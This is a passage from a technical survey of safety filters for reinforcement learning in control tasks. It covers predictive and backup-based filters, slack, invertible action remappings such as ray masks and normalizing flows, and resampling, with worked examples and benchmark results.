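Such a filter may change an action several steps before a violation would occur. Suppose a car travelling at speed 1 can accelerate or brake by at most 1, so it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. The car is 0.52 from a wall, and the agent proposes an acceleration of +1. No action could cause a collision within the next time step of 0.1, but only hard braking leaves enough room to stop. The filter therefore changes +1 to about −0.8, roughly five steps before the car would have hit the wall.

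The horizon, the length of the plan, must be long enough for the manoeuvre that makes the system safe. Braking from speed 1 takes ten steps, so if plans have only five steps and must end at a standstill, this car has no valid plan, however far away the wall is. A longer horizon is therefore less restrictive, but it makes the optimization problem larger. If the designer drops the requirement on the final state, a short horizon makes the filter too permissive, because the wall comes within the horizon only when it is too late to stop.

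Predictive filters also have the aliasing problem. When the cost depends only on the first action, the filter considers the first actions that have a safe continuation and executes the one closest to the proposal, which is again a projection. At 0.52 from the wall, every proposal above −0.8 becomes −0.8. For nonlinear systems, the set of such first actions may not be convex, so a small change in the proposal can also make the executed action jump.

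Even so, planning during training can help. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy chose the curvature of the path for a drifting car. The filter changed the policy's choices heavily at first and less as training went on, and training converged faster than without the filter. Large sideways errors still ended some early episodes.

### When no action is safe enough

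The constraints can also contradict each other or require more than the motors can deliver. The program then has no solution, but the filter must still output an action. Kushwaha and Biron let each constraint fall short by a slack ξ ≥ 0 and add κξ to the squared distance that the filter minimizes. They prove that if κ is large enough, the slack stays at zero whenever some action satisfies every constraint.

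At 0.4 from the wall, with a cap of 0.8 and a proposal of 1, κ must be at least 0.4 for the filter to enforce the cap. With κ = 0.1, the filter executes 0.95, even though 0.8 was possible. A proposal of 1.2 would yield 1.15, so a policy rewarded for speed has an incentive to exaggerate its proposals. Squaring the slack is worse in one respect, because the filter then exceeds the cap whenever the proposal does. With a weight of 10, it would execute about 0.82 for the original proposal of 1.

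Slack keeps the program solvable, but it does not make a safe action available. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's navigation tasks, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could move away from a wall. Their filter looks only one step ahead, and it used slack on 10.6% of steps. SAC with the filter was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for SAC with a learned penalty and no filter. A larger safety margin only increased the slack.

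Even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter's optimization problem unsolvable. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second optimization problem with softened constraints. This second problem always has a solution, and it steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

### How often backup-based filters intervene

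Another way to guarantee an answer is to keep a backup policy ready. Filters that do this differ greatly in how often they override the proposal. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The backup barrier filter solves the kind of program that Yun and colleagues use. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the original controller followed by the backup policy, and switches to the backup policy if that combination is unsafe. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the proposal if the backup policy could safely take over at at least one of them.

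In one simulation, a robot had to get through a hallway while a faster obstacle moved along it, and the only place to avoid the obstacle was a side pocket. In the other, a car drove on a highway with another vehicle in the next lane. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Filter | Proposals left alone, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Proposals left alone, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier filter | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
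| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket. They accept a proposal only if the backup policy could take over now or one step later, so they reject some actions that would be safe if the robot carried on for longer. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. If the search horizon is too short, the two methods behave almost identically.

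These were fixed controllers, so the ranking may not carry over to training. Gatekeeper changes fewer proposals, so more of the data reflects what the policy chose. But when it intervenes, the rejected proposal has no influence on the executed action, whereas the barrier filter's output still changes as the proposal moves along the boundary. Gatekeeper also simulates the policy several steps ahead, so its decisions depend on the weights θ, and the simple log-probability gradient is no longer exact. Shielding avoids this problem if it holds the proposed action fixed during its single simulated step.

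### How model error reaches the policy

The learning problem stays consistent even when the filter's model is wrong, because the critic learns from what the real system did and the correction Jacobian describes the filter as implemented. Training therefore optimizes the policy for the mistaken filter. If the filter is too lax in a region that offers reward, the policy will learn to go there.

In the wall example, suppose the vehicle moves 10% faster than the model predicts. With a gain of 10, when the vehicle is 0.06 from the wall, the filter allows a speed of 0.6, and the vehicle travels 0.066 in the next step and hits the wall. With a gain of 2, the distance to the wall shrinks by 22% per step instead of 20%, and the vehicle stays safe. A low gain therefore tolerates some model error, but it makes the approach slower.

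Kushwaha and Biron studied the problem with models learned from data, tightening each constraint by a margin meant to cover 95% of the model's prediction errors. On the policies that training produced, the margin covered as little as 3%. The original data came from a controller with very little added noise, so the state almost entirely determined its actions, and the regression could not separate the effect of the actions from that of the state. For one quadrotor, the model had the wrong sign for a motor's effect on vertical speed, so a filter using it can push that motor the wrong way.

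More random variation in the data largely fixed this, raising median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margin without improving the model also restored coverage, but the margins grew 5 to 13 times and left the motors too little room to satisfy some constraints. Dalal and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. When they held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model fitted its data better but the safety layer worked less well, probably for the same reason.

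Kushwaha and Biron replaced the learned model with the simulator's own equations, which cut the one-step error by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the results hardly changed. When the three-dimensional quadrotor was made 5% heavier, every episode still had a violation because the motors had too little power in reserve.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by including the model's error in the barrier condition for the real system. A larger error usually calls for a larger margin, which can lower the agent's return. For each trained policy, Kushwaha and Biron worked down a preset list of margins from the largest, using a statistical test of whether at most 5% of episodes were unsafe. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that had passed. On a simulated walking robot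 with a speed limit, the margins they kept were two or four times the original, and the average return fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly.

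## Remapping every action into the safe set

An invertible remapping avoids action aliasing by mapping each proposed action to its own safe action. Because the unsafe proposals must also fit inside the safe set, the map has to move the safe ones to make room. The learner keeps its gradient, but the system no longer executes even safe actions as proposed.

### Rescaling an interval

The simplest remapping squeezes each coordinate separately. If a coordinate ranges from l to u, and its safe part from l′ to u′, the layer executes

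ã = l′ + (a − l)(u′ − l′)/(u − l).

The safe set must be a box, so that the limits on one coordinate do not depend on the others. In the running example, a₁ ranges from −1 to 1 and is safe up to 0.2, so the remapping is ã₁ = −0.4 + 0.6a₁. The second coordinate does not change.

The layer now executes a proposal of 0.8 as 0.08. The reward's slope at 0.08 is −0.16, and the chain rule multiplies this by the remapping's slope of 0.6, so the policy receives a gradient of −0.096, where projection would give it zero. The best executed value, 0, corresponds to a proposal of 2/3, and the policy moves towards that proposal from any starting point.

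It moves slowly, though. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, each update closes 7.2% of the remaining gap, compared with 20% without a filter. The factor of 0.6 applies twice because it shrinks both the gradient and the effect of each change in the proposal. After 20 updates, the proposal is about 0.70 and the executed value about 0.02. The policy then loses 0.0003 in reward, whereas the stalled projection policy lost 0.04.

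If the best action lies beyond the boundary, at (0.6, 0.5), the gradient pushes the first coordinate of the proposal toward 1, which the layer executes as 0.2. This is the best safe value, but it is harder to reach than under projection, where any proposal beyond the boundary gives the same value. Many policy networks keep their outputs between −1 and 1 with a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which flattens out near both ends, so progress slows as the proposal nears 1.

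Narrow safe sets make the shrinkage severe. If the safe interval is only 0.02 wide, the factor is 0.01 and gradients shrink a hundredfold. Exploration also shrinks, so if the policy has a standard deviation of 0.3, the executed actions vary by only about 0.003. The lost reward in that state may be small, since no safe action is more than 0.02 from the best one, unless the reward changes steeply over that range. The network also shares its weights between states, so states with wide safe sets will dominate the updates.

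### One output, different actions

The safe set usually changes with the state, so the map does too. Suppose the vehicle in the running example is a distance b from the wall, so that a₁ ≤ b is safe. Rescaling then gives ã₁ = (b − 1)/2 + a₁(b + 1)/2.

| Distance to the wall | Executed a₁ when the policy outputs 0 | Output needed to execute 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
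| 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Under projection, a policy could keep its distance from the wall by always outputting zero, but under rescaling it has to learn to output (1 − b)/(1 + b). A network can learn this if its input includes the distance. If the safe set depends on something the policy cannot observe, the same output will lead to different actions, and the policy cannot compensate.

With policy-side training, the critic receives the executed action, so it doesn't have to learn the function, but the policy still does. The same dependence makes it risky to adjust the filter after training. If an engineer tightens the limit from 0.2 to 0.1, projection still executes (0, 0.5) unchanged, but rescaling executes the trained output of 2/3 as −0.08 instead of 0.

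### Maps along rays

A box is often a poor fit for the safe set. A quadrotor climbs according to the sum of its thrusts and rotates according to their difference, so the limits on one thrust depend on the other. When Stolz and colleagues required the safe set of a two-dimensional quadrotor to be a box, their search often had no solution.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, introduced a map for any bounded convex set with flat faces and a known interior point. Shift the set so that this point lies at zero, and describe it by the inequalities Fᵢ · w ≤ gᵢ. The gauge function

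γ(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢ · v)/gᵢ

equals 1 on the boundary of the set and 0.5 halfway there. The policy network outputs a point v in the box from −1 to 1, and the gauge map turns it into

G(v) = v‖v‖∞/γ(v),

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest coordinate of v in absolute value. The map keeps the direction of v, and it sends a point halfway to the edge of the box to the point halfway to the edge of the safe set. Computing it takes one maximum over the constraints, while projection needs an optimization at every step.

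Tabas and Zhang get the interior point from a linear controller known to be safe. They add its action back after the mapping, so when the network outputs zero, the linear controller's action is executed. They trained the network with DDPG to keep the frequency steady in a simulated nine-node power grid. The trained controller cost less to run than safe linear controllers, with the same safety guarantee, and it also outperformed DDPG with penalties for violations.

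The ray mask of Stolz and colleagues rests on the same idea. With c as the centre of the safe set, it executes

ã = c + (λₛ/λ)(a − c),

where λₛ and λ are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the safe set and of the whole action space. The gauge map measures the network's output from the middle of its box, while the ray mask measures it from c. If the interior point is the middle of the box, the two maps are identical.

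Stolz and colleagues state that the ray mask is equivalent to coordinate rescaling when the safe set is a box. That holds only if the safe box and the action-space box have the same centre and proportions. The boxes in the running example don't meet this condition, so the two rules executed different actions.

Walter and colleagues point out that a ray mask doesn't need a convex safe set, only one that is star-shaped around c, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from c to each of its points. A safe set made of separate pieces is harder to handle. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but cannot drive straight on, the safe steering angles form two intervals. No continuous map from the full range of steering angles can cover both intervals without also covering the unsafe angles between them, because a continuous map keeps a connected range connected.

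Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask's correction Jacobian has full rank wherever it exists, so no direction of the gradient disappears. The gradient can still shrink, which they illustrate with a round safe set centered in a round action space. They conclude that only the component along the ray shrinks. This is true if the sideways component is measured as an angle. In ordinary coordinates, the map multiplies every action by the ratio of the safe set's radius to the action space's radius, so all components of the gradient shrink equally.

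To disturb safe actions less, Walter and colleagues also propose a hyperbolic ray mask:

ã = c + λₛ · [tanh(λₐ/λₛ)/tanh(λ/λₛ)] · d.

Here λₐ is the distance from c to the proposal, and d is the unit vector in that direction. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones, so the mask moves most safe proposals only slightly and packs the unsafe ones into a thin layer inside the boundary. The table compares the masks in the running example. Its last column shows how far the executed action moves along the ray when the proposal (0.8, −0.4) moves slightly outward.

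| Mask and centre | Executes (0.8, −0.4) as | Executes (0, 0.5) as | Movement along the ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, centre (−0.4, 0) | (0.11, −0.17) | (−0.10, 0.38) | 43% |
| Linear, centre (0, 0) | (0.16, −0.08) | (0, 0.5) | 20% |
| Hyperbolic, centre (−0.4, 0) | (0.19, −0.20) | (0.002, 0.502) | 7% |

Placing the centre at the stopping action, (0, 0), leaves the best action where it is, so the choice of interior point matters as well as the formula. The hyperbolic mask also leaves the best action almost unchanged, but it weakens the gradient for distant proposals. The theorem guarantees full rank in exact arithmetic, but in single precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9. If a proposal is more than about nine times as far from the centre as the boundary is, the computed gradient along the ray is zero, and the policy can stall much as it does under projection.

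### The probability of the executed action

Unlike projection, a one-to-one map with a non-zero Jacobian determinant gives the executed action an ordinary probability density. It differs from the proposal's density only because the map squeezes the space:

log π̃(ã | s) = log π(a | s) − log |det J|,

where J is the correction Jacobian. For coordinate rescaling, the determinant is the product of the factors, which is 0.6 in the running example and adds 0.51 to the log-probability. For a linear ray mask or a gauge map in d dimensions, it is the scaling factor along the ray raised to the power d. The linear mask centred on (−0.4, 0) multiplies the offset of (0.8, −0.4) by 0.43, so the determinant is about 0.18 and the correction is +1.69. For the hyperbolic mask, the determinant is the slope along the ray times (λ̃/λₐ)ᵈ⁻¹, where λ̃ is the distance from c to the executed action.

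PPO does not need this correction. Stolz and colleagues prove that the determinant drops out of the policy gradient because, for a given executed action, it does not depend on the policy's weights. It also cancels in PPO's probability ratios. The learner can store the proposed actions and their log-probabilities and treat the remapping as part of the environment.

The correction does matter in SAC, which adds a bonus of −α log π to the reward, where α is a weight, to keep the policy random. If the designer uses the executed action's log-probability, the bonus includes α log |det J|. In a state where the safe interval is 0.02 wide, that term is −4.6α, so the agent prefers states with wider safe intervals even if the task reward is the same. Using the proposal's log-probability removes this preference. Both objectives are legitimate, but they can lead to different policies. Under a ray mask,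 the determinant also varies with the proposal's direction, so it changes the policy's update within a single state.

### Ray masks and projection under SHAC

Walter and colleagues also ran the SHAC experiments described earlier with the linear ray mask. They used ten random seeds for each version and found the centre by fitting a zonotope inside the safe set. The returns and steps below exclude runs that got stuck. A run counts as converged once its return comes within 5% of its final value.

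| Task | Result | No filter | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Return | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | Steps to converge | 12,800 | 23,400 | 27,400 |
| | Stuck runs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | Return | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | Steps to converge | 20,400 | 45,700 | 67,100 |
| | Stuck runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy management | Return | −114,000 | −89,000 | −8,800 |
| | Steps to converge | 260,000 | 367,000 | 709,000 |
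| | Stuck runs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ray mask never got stuck, and it matched or beat projection's return on every task. Its advantage is less certain than it looks from the averages, because the 95% confidence intervals on the quadrotor overlap (−394 to −265 for projection, −307 to −197 for the mask), and projection's two stuck runs on the pendulum, against none for the mask, could be chance. The mask also converged more slowly on all three tasks, although a run that keeps improving for longer will take longer to reach its final level.

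The mask clearly improves energy management by a large margin, but its full-rank Jacobian may not be the reason. Walter and colleagues attribute projection's gain on this task to smaller gradients, which stabilize SHAC's learning, and the same explanation could apply to the mask. If so, the smaller gradients that slow learning on the other tasks help on this one. The gain may also be specific to SHAC, since the same mask severely hindered PPO on this task.

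The mask was also slower to compute. On the pendulum, SHAC took about 10 times as long with the ray mask as without a filter, and about 5 times as long with projection. Most of the extra time went into finding the safe set's centre and edge from constraints on the next state. When the designer can specify the safe action set directly, the centre is already available and the mask is much faster to compute.

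### Three changes to the ray mask

Walter and colleagues tried three modifications: the per-sample loss described earlier ("penalty" in the table), a pass-through gradient, and the hyperbolic map. The table shows how many runs out of ten got stuck.

| Version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection with penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
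| Linear ray mask with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear ray mask, pass-through gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty brought projection up to the level of training without a filter. It helped the linear ray mask much less, only speeding up learning on the quadrotor. Walter and colleagues explain that a ray mask moves safe proposals too, so the penalty always applies and constantly pulls the policy towards the centre.

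Coordinate rescaling shows how much such a pull can reduce reward. In the running example, the gap between the proposed and executed actions is 0.4(a₁ + 1), which is zero only at a₁ = −1. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy settles at a proposal of about 0.15, which the layer executes as −0.31. The reward is then about −0.095, worse than the −0.04 that a stalled projection policy earns. Under projection, the same penalty leaves the best safe action optimal, so a designer should not reuse one rule's penalty weight for the other.

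The pass-through version replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix, so the gradient reaches the policy unchanged. On the quadrotor, the runs that converged did as well as training without a filter. The gradient still points in the right direction if the best action is safe. If it is unsafe, Walter and colleagues predict that the policy will settle where the line from the centre to the best action leaves the safe set. With the best action at (0.6, 0.5), that point is (0.2, 0.3), while the best safe action is (0.2, 0.5). This may explain the stuck runs on energy management, where some of the best actions are unsafe. On the balancing tasks, the larger gradients act like a higher learning rate, which could also have stopped some runs from converging.

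The hyperbolic mask alone did worse than projection on the two balancing tasks, which surprised Walter and colleagues. With the penalty, it gave the best result of any version on the quadrotor, and all ten runs converged on every task, though one pendulum run took much longer than the rest. The combination makes sense because the penalty restores the gradient that the hyperbolic map weakens far from the boundary. The penalty also hardly disturbs safe proposals, because this map barely moves them.

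### Ray masks under PPO

Stolz and colleagues tested their masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten seeds. Besides the ray mask, they used a generator mask for safe sets that are zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ, where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1 and the columns of the matrix G are its generators. The policy outputs β directly, and the layer executes c + Gβ. If there are more generators than action coordinates, several outputs lead to the same action, so this map is not invertible. The correct gradient for the centre μ of the policy's distribution, which has covariance Σ, is then

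Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(ã − c − Gμ).

If G is square and invertible, this reduces to the ordinary gradient of the proposal's log-probability. The table shows average returns after training. In the comparison labelled "replacement", a random safe action replaces any unsafe proposal.

| Task | Safe share of the action space | No filter | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past an obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 |
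| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

Both masks did much better than replacement on the first and last tasks and about as well on the quadrotors. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues infer that masks outperform replacement when the safe set is not too small. Walker2D does not fit that pattern, because it has the smallest safe set but the masks' largest lead. Its constraint caps the combined effort of the joints and is the same in every state. The policy therefore never had to adjust to a changing map, which may have helped.

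The Walker2D result without a filter is not a fair measure of PPO, because every violation ended the episode. With no power limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask. The generator mask probably did worse on Walker2D because its 36 generators gave the policy 36 outputs to control six joints. In a preliminary test with 12 generators, it did better than the ray mask. The experiments did not include projection, so they do not show whether projection or remapping suits PPO better.

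### Leaving safe actions alone

A one-to-one map cannot keep every safe action in place and also bring unsafe ones into the safe set, because the safe actions already occupy all the places there. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, relax the requirement. They divide the action space into pieces and use a smooth invertible map on each piece, but allow different pieces to land in the same place. The density of an executed action is then a sum over all the pieces that reach it:

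π̃(ã | s) = Σₖ π(gₖ⁻¹(ã) | s) · |det J of gₖ⁻¹ at ã|,

where gₖ is the map for piece k. In their version, the pieces are the boxes of a regular grid. The layer leaves safe boxes alone, and shifts and scales each unsafe box onto the nearest safe one.

Suppose the grid in the running example divides a₁ into five intervals of width 0.4. The intervals from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 1 are unsafe, and the remapping shifts both onto the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The proposals 0, 0.4 and 0.8 are therefore all executed as 0. For a policy centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the density of the executed action at 0 is the sum of the policy's densities at these three proposals, 0.04 + 0.55 + 1.33 ≈ 1.91.

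As under projection, several proposals map to the same executed action, but here those proposals are isolated points. A small change to any of them changes the executed action by the same amount, so the layer does not weaken the gradient. The disadvantage is that the map jumps between pieces. For example, the layer executes a proposal of 0.59 as 0.19 and a proposal of 0.61 as −0.19. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that such jumps may complicate training and that a grid is practical only when the action has few coordinates.

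They tested the layer on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded behaviour, here that of highway drivers filmed by drones. The policy chose two accelerations at each step. When the policy was a normal distribution, it crashed or left the road in 13% of runs without the safety layer and in none with it. The average position error rose from 0.47 without the layer to 0.59 with it. Adding the layer only after training gave almost the same error, 0.60. The difference between training with the layer and adding it afterwards was much smaller than their theory allows. They prove that in the worst case the imitation error grows with the square of the episode's length if the layer is missing during training, but only in proportion to the length if it is present.

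### Learned maps

If the safe set has an awkward shape, a neural network can learn the map. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible layers that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024), in *FlowPG*, train one to turn a uniform distribution over a box into a uniform distribution over the permitted actions in each state. Every layer splits its input z into two parts. It copies z₁ and changes z₂ to

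x₂ = (z₂ − t(z₁, s)) · exp(−k(z₁, s)),

where t and k are neural networks that also receive the state. The step is easy to reverse, because the copied part is enough to recompute t and k. The log-probability of the result is

log p(x) = log p(z) − Σ log |det Jᵢ|,

with one term per layer. Each determinant is simply the exponential of minus the sum of the k values. After this training, the flow's weights stay fixed, and the policy learns which point of the box to output. Its gradient passes back through the flow.

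The training data must cover the permitted set. Brahmanage and colleagues generated a million permitted actions for tasks such as Reacher and HalfCheetah. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle bouncing around inside the set, because only 4% to 5% of uniformly drawn actions were permitted.

A learned map is only approximate. On random inputs, the flow produced a permitted action 99.98% of the time for Reacher, 97% for HalfCheetah and 86% for a bike-sharing task. On HalfCheetah, it could reach only 78% of the permitted actions, so the best one might be out of reach. The method therefore still projects any action that fails the check, and the guarantee comes from this projection. Like the ray mask, flows have difficulty when the permitted set is in separate pieces, because a continuous flow has to leave a bridge of forbidden actions between them.

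FlowPG achieved higher returns than the Frank-Wolfe method described earlier on Reacher and bike sharing, and similar returns on three running and hopping robots. It also trained two to three times as fast.

Later work removed the need for sample actions. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) builds each transformation directly from the constraint functions instead of learning it. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps a learned flow, called CV-Flows, but trains it by minimizing

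λ · CV(x, s) − log |det J|,

where CV is the amount by which the flow's output x violates the constraints and λ is 1,000. The violation term pushes outputs into the permitted set, and the determinant term stops them from bunching together there.

CV-Flows works with SAC, and it avoids computing the determinant during reinforcement learning. If the flow turns a standard normal distribution into a uniform one over the permitted set, the executed action's log-probability is approximately

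log μ(z | s) + ‖z‖²/2 + K(s),

where μ is the policy's distribution over the flow's inputs z. Without the middle term, the agent struggled to learn on every task. The method drops K(s) because it is the same for all permitted actions in a state. It does differ between states, however, since it depends on the size of the permitted set. Dropping it removes the preference for states with more room that SAC would otherwise have.

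### The 2023 benchmark and later tests

Kasaura and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods in 2023, with 13 algorithms, ten seeds and a range of constraints on four simulated robots. Their own remapping, radial squashing, is the forerunner of the hyperbolic ray mask:

ã = c + tanh(‖a − c‖/‖b − c‖)(b − c),

where b is the point at which the ray through the proposal leaves the safe set. It accepts proposals of any size and never quite reaches the boundary. The table compares it with environment-side projection and a penalty.

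| Task and constraint | TD3, projection with penalty | TD3, radial squashing | SAC, projection with penalty | SAC, radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, small disc | 19.7 | 18.8 | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| Reacher, ellipse that changes with the arm's angle | 18.5 | 17.8 | 18.5 | −2.3 |
| HalfCheetah, power limit | 8,475 | 8,736 | 9,973 | 7,904 |
| Hopper, power limit | 3,295 | 3,305 | 3,278 | 3,190 |
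| Walker2D, power limit | 4,898 | 4,341 | 4,595 | 4,319 |

Kasaura and colleagues found that radial squashing was competitive under TD3 but rarely better than projection with a penalty. Differentiating through the projection took much longer than radial squashing and brought no clear gain. They recommended the simple projection baseline as a starting point. For each run, they reported the best policy found during training, so the results don't show whether performance later collapsed.

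Mixing the two training routes also hurt performance badly in the benchmark. On the Reacher disc, TD3 without a penalty scored −4.7 with the routes mixed and 17.8 with environment-side training. The benchmark also compared the Frank-Wolfe method with projection using a correctly implemented penalty. Both scored 19.7 on the Reacher disc, but on HalfCheetah Frank-Wolfe scored 6,213 and projection scored 8,475.

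Kasaura and colleagues do not explain the two poor results of radial squashing with SAC. SAC's randomness bonus may be responsible. The SAC implementation they adapted normally adjusts the bonus to keep the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, near minus the number of action coordinates, which is −2 for Reacher. The permitted disc has an area of only 0.157, so the highest possible entropy, that of a uniform policy, is −1.85. If the benchmark kept the default, the policy had to stay almost uniform over the disc and could not settle on good actions. TD3 has no such bonus, and it did well with the same map.

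The CV-Flows experiments reused several of these constraints. Returns on the robot tasks were comparable to those of projection with a penalty, but far fewer actions needed correcting. The table shows the percentage of training steps on which the method's action was not permitted and the backup projection had to correct it.

| Task and constraint | TD3-style projection with penalty | SAC, projection with penalty | FlowPG | CV-Flows |
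|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, small disc | 82.5 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.7 |
| HalfCheetah, power limit | 73.6 | 46.7 | 61.1 | 5.0 |
| Walker2D, power limit | 30.6 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Reacher, non-convex set | 98.2 | 97.0 | 24.8 | 0.01 |

FlowPG's 61% on HalfCheetah is far below the 97% accuracy its flow had on random inputs under the same constraint. Training pushes a policy toward high-value actions, which may lie near the edge of the permitted set, where a learned map is most likely to be wrong. Evaluations of a flow should therefore measure its accuracy on the inputs that the trained policy produces.

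CV-Flows also ran about ten times as fast as the projection methods on non-convex sets, where each projection takes a lot of computation. It performed worse when the safe set had to come from a learned linear model like the one Dalal and colleagues use. On the two spaceship tasks, 11% to 12% of episodes still ended in a violation, because neither the flow nor the backup projection can correct an error in the set.

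Hung and colleagues found that FlowPG and the Frank-Wolfe method kept actions within the permitted set but earned lower rewards than their own resampling method.

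## Resampling, masking and replacing unsafe actions

Projection, barrier filters and remappings turn an unsafe proposal into a safe action that depends on the proposal. Resampling and replacement (with a random safe action or a fallback controller's action) discard the unsafe proposal. Masking gives unsafe actions a probability of zero, so the policy never proposes them.

None of these rules needs a measure of distance between actions, so they also suit discrete actions, where "nearest" may have no meaning. The drawback is that the size and direction of a rejected proposal do not affect what the system does, so the learner can find out from it only whether to make unsafe proposals less often.

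### How many draws resampling needs

Resampling needs only a yes-or-no safety check, but it may have to run that check many times. If each draw is safe with probability Z, the filter needs 1/Z draws on average. The table shows this average for the first coordinate of the running example, where a₁ ≤ 0.2 is safe, assuming the policy is a normal distribution and the action has no outer limits.

| Centre | Standard deviation | Safe draws | Average number of draws | Average executed a₁ |
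|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% | 2 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% | 6 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 44 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 261 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0000001% | 1 billion | 0.18 |

The last row shows the dangerous case. Policies usually narrow their spread as training goes on, and if this happens while the centre is still unsafe, the filter may not find a safe action in time. A real-time system therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback action to execute when it reaches that limit.

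### The normalizing term

Under resampling, a safe action a has the density

π̃(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s),

and unsafe actions have density zero. The gradient of this truncated distribution's log-probability has two terms:

∇θ log π̃(a | s) = ∇θ log π(a | s) − ∇θ log Z(s).

The second term, the normalizing term, depends on the policy's weights through Z, since moving the centre of the distribution changes how much of it is safe. This term is easy to forget because Z does not depend on the action.

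For a centre of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the gradient of log Z with respect to the centre is about −7.9. The correct gradient for an executed action a₁ is therefore

(a₁ − 0.8)/0.09 + 7.9.

This is +0.7 for an executed action of 0.15 and −1.0 for an executed action of 0. It changes sign at 0.088, the average executed action, so the centre moves up when actions larger than the average do well and down when smaller ones do well.

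Without the 7.9 term, the gradient is −6.7 or lower for every safe action. A constant reward should not move the policy, but a constant reward of 1 now gives an average push of −7.9, towards the safe set, and a constant reward of −1 gives an average push of +7.9, which moves the centre deeper into the unsafe region. In the running example, with the second coordinate centred on −0.4, the average reward under resampling is −0.92. The faulty gradient averages +7.3, while the correct one is about −0.002.

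Using the advantage instead of the reward removes this error on average, because the missing term is the same for every action in a state and advantages average to zero. This holds only if the critic estimates the average correctly, and any error in its estimate is multiplied by 7.9.

Leaving out Z causes a further problem in PPO, which reuses each batch for several updates and needs Z in its probability ratios too. Suppose an update moves the centre from 0.8 to 0.77. For executed actions between 0 and 0.2, the true probability ratios lie between 0.96 and 1.03, so the filtered policy has hardly changed. Computed without Z, the ratios lie between 1.21 and 1.30. PPO commonly stops raising the probability of a good action once its ratio passes 1.2, but it keeps lowering the probability of bad ones. In that range, further updates on this batch would therefore only make the actions that did badly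 less likely, which moves the centre back out.

### Correct ways to credit a redraw

The direct remedy is to include the term. With discrete actions, Z is a sum of probabilities. If the safe set is a box and the policy draws each coordinate independently, Z is a product of one-dimensional probabilities that standard statistics libraries can compute. Other shapes need an approximation.

Alternatively, the learner can credit the first proposal and treat the redraws as noise in the environment. It stores the first draw, even if the filter rejected it, along with its log-probability and the return that followed. This is exact if the redraws come from a distribution that the update does not change, such as a frozen copy of the policy. If they come from the current policy, the result in each state is the full gradient multiplied by Z. Its direction is correct, but when 2.3% of draws are accepted,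 it is 44 times too small.

Crediting every draw, including the rejected ones, restores the full strength without computing Z. In the example, the 43 rejected draws contribute +0.18 each on average, which adds up to the missing 7.9. The estimate is noisier because one return multiplies the sum of 44 random terms.

### The best centre may be unsafe

Even with the correct gradient, resampling can favour unsafe proposals. In the running example, if the standard deviation stays at 0.3, the best centre for the first coordinate is about 0.74, although the best action is 0. A policy centred on 0 executes widely scattered actions and loses 0.064 in reward on average. When the policy is centred on 0.74, only the thin lower tail of its distribution passes the filter, so the executed actions cluster around 0.08 and the average loss falls to 0.018. Moving the centre reduces the noise in the executed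 actions, but each action then takes about 28 draws.

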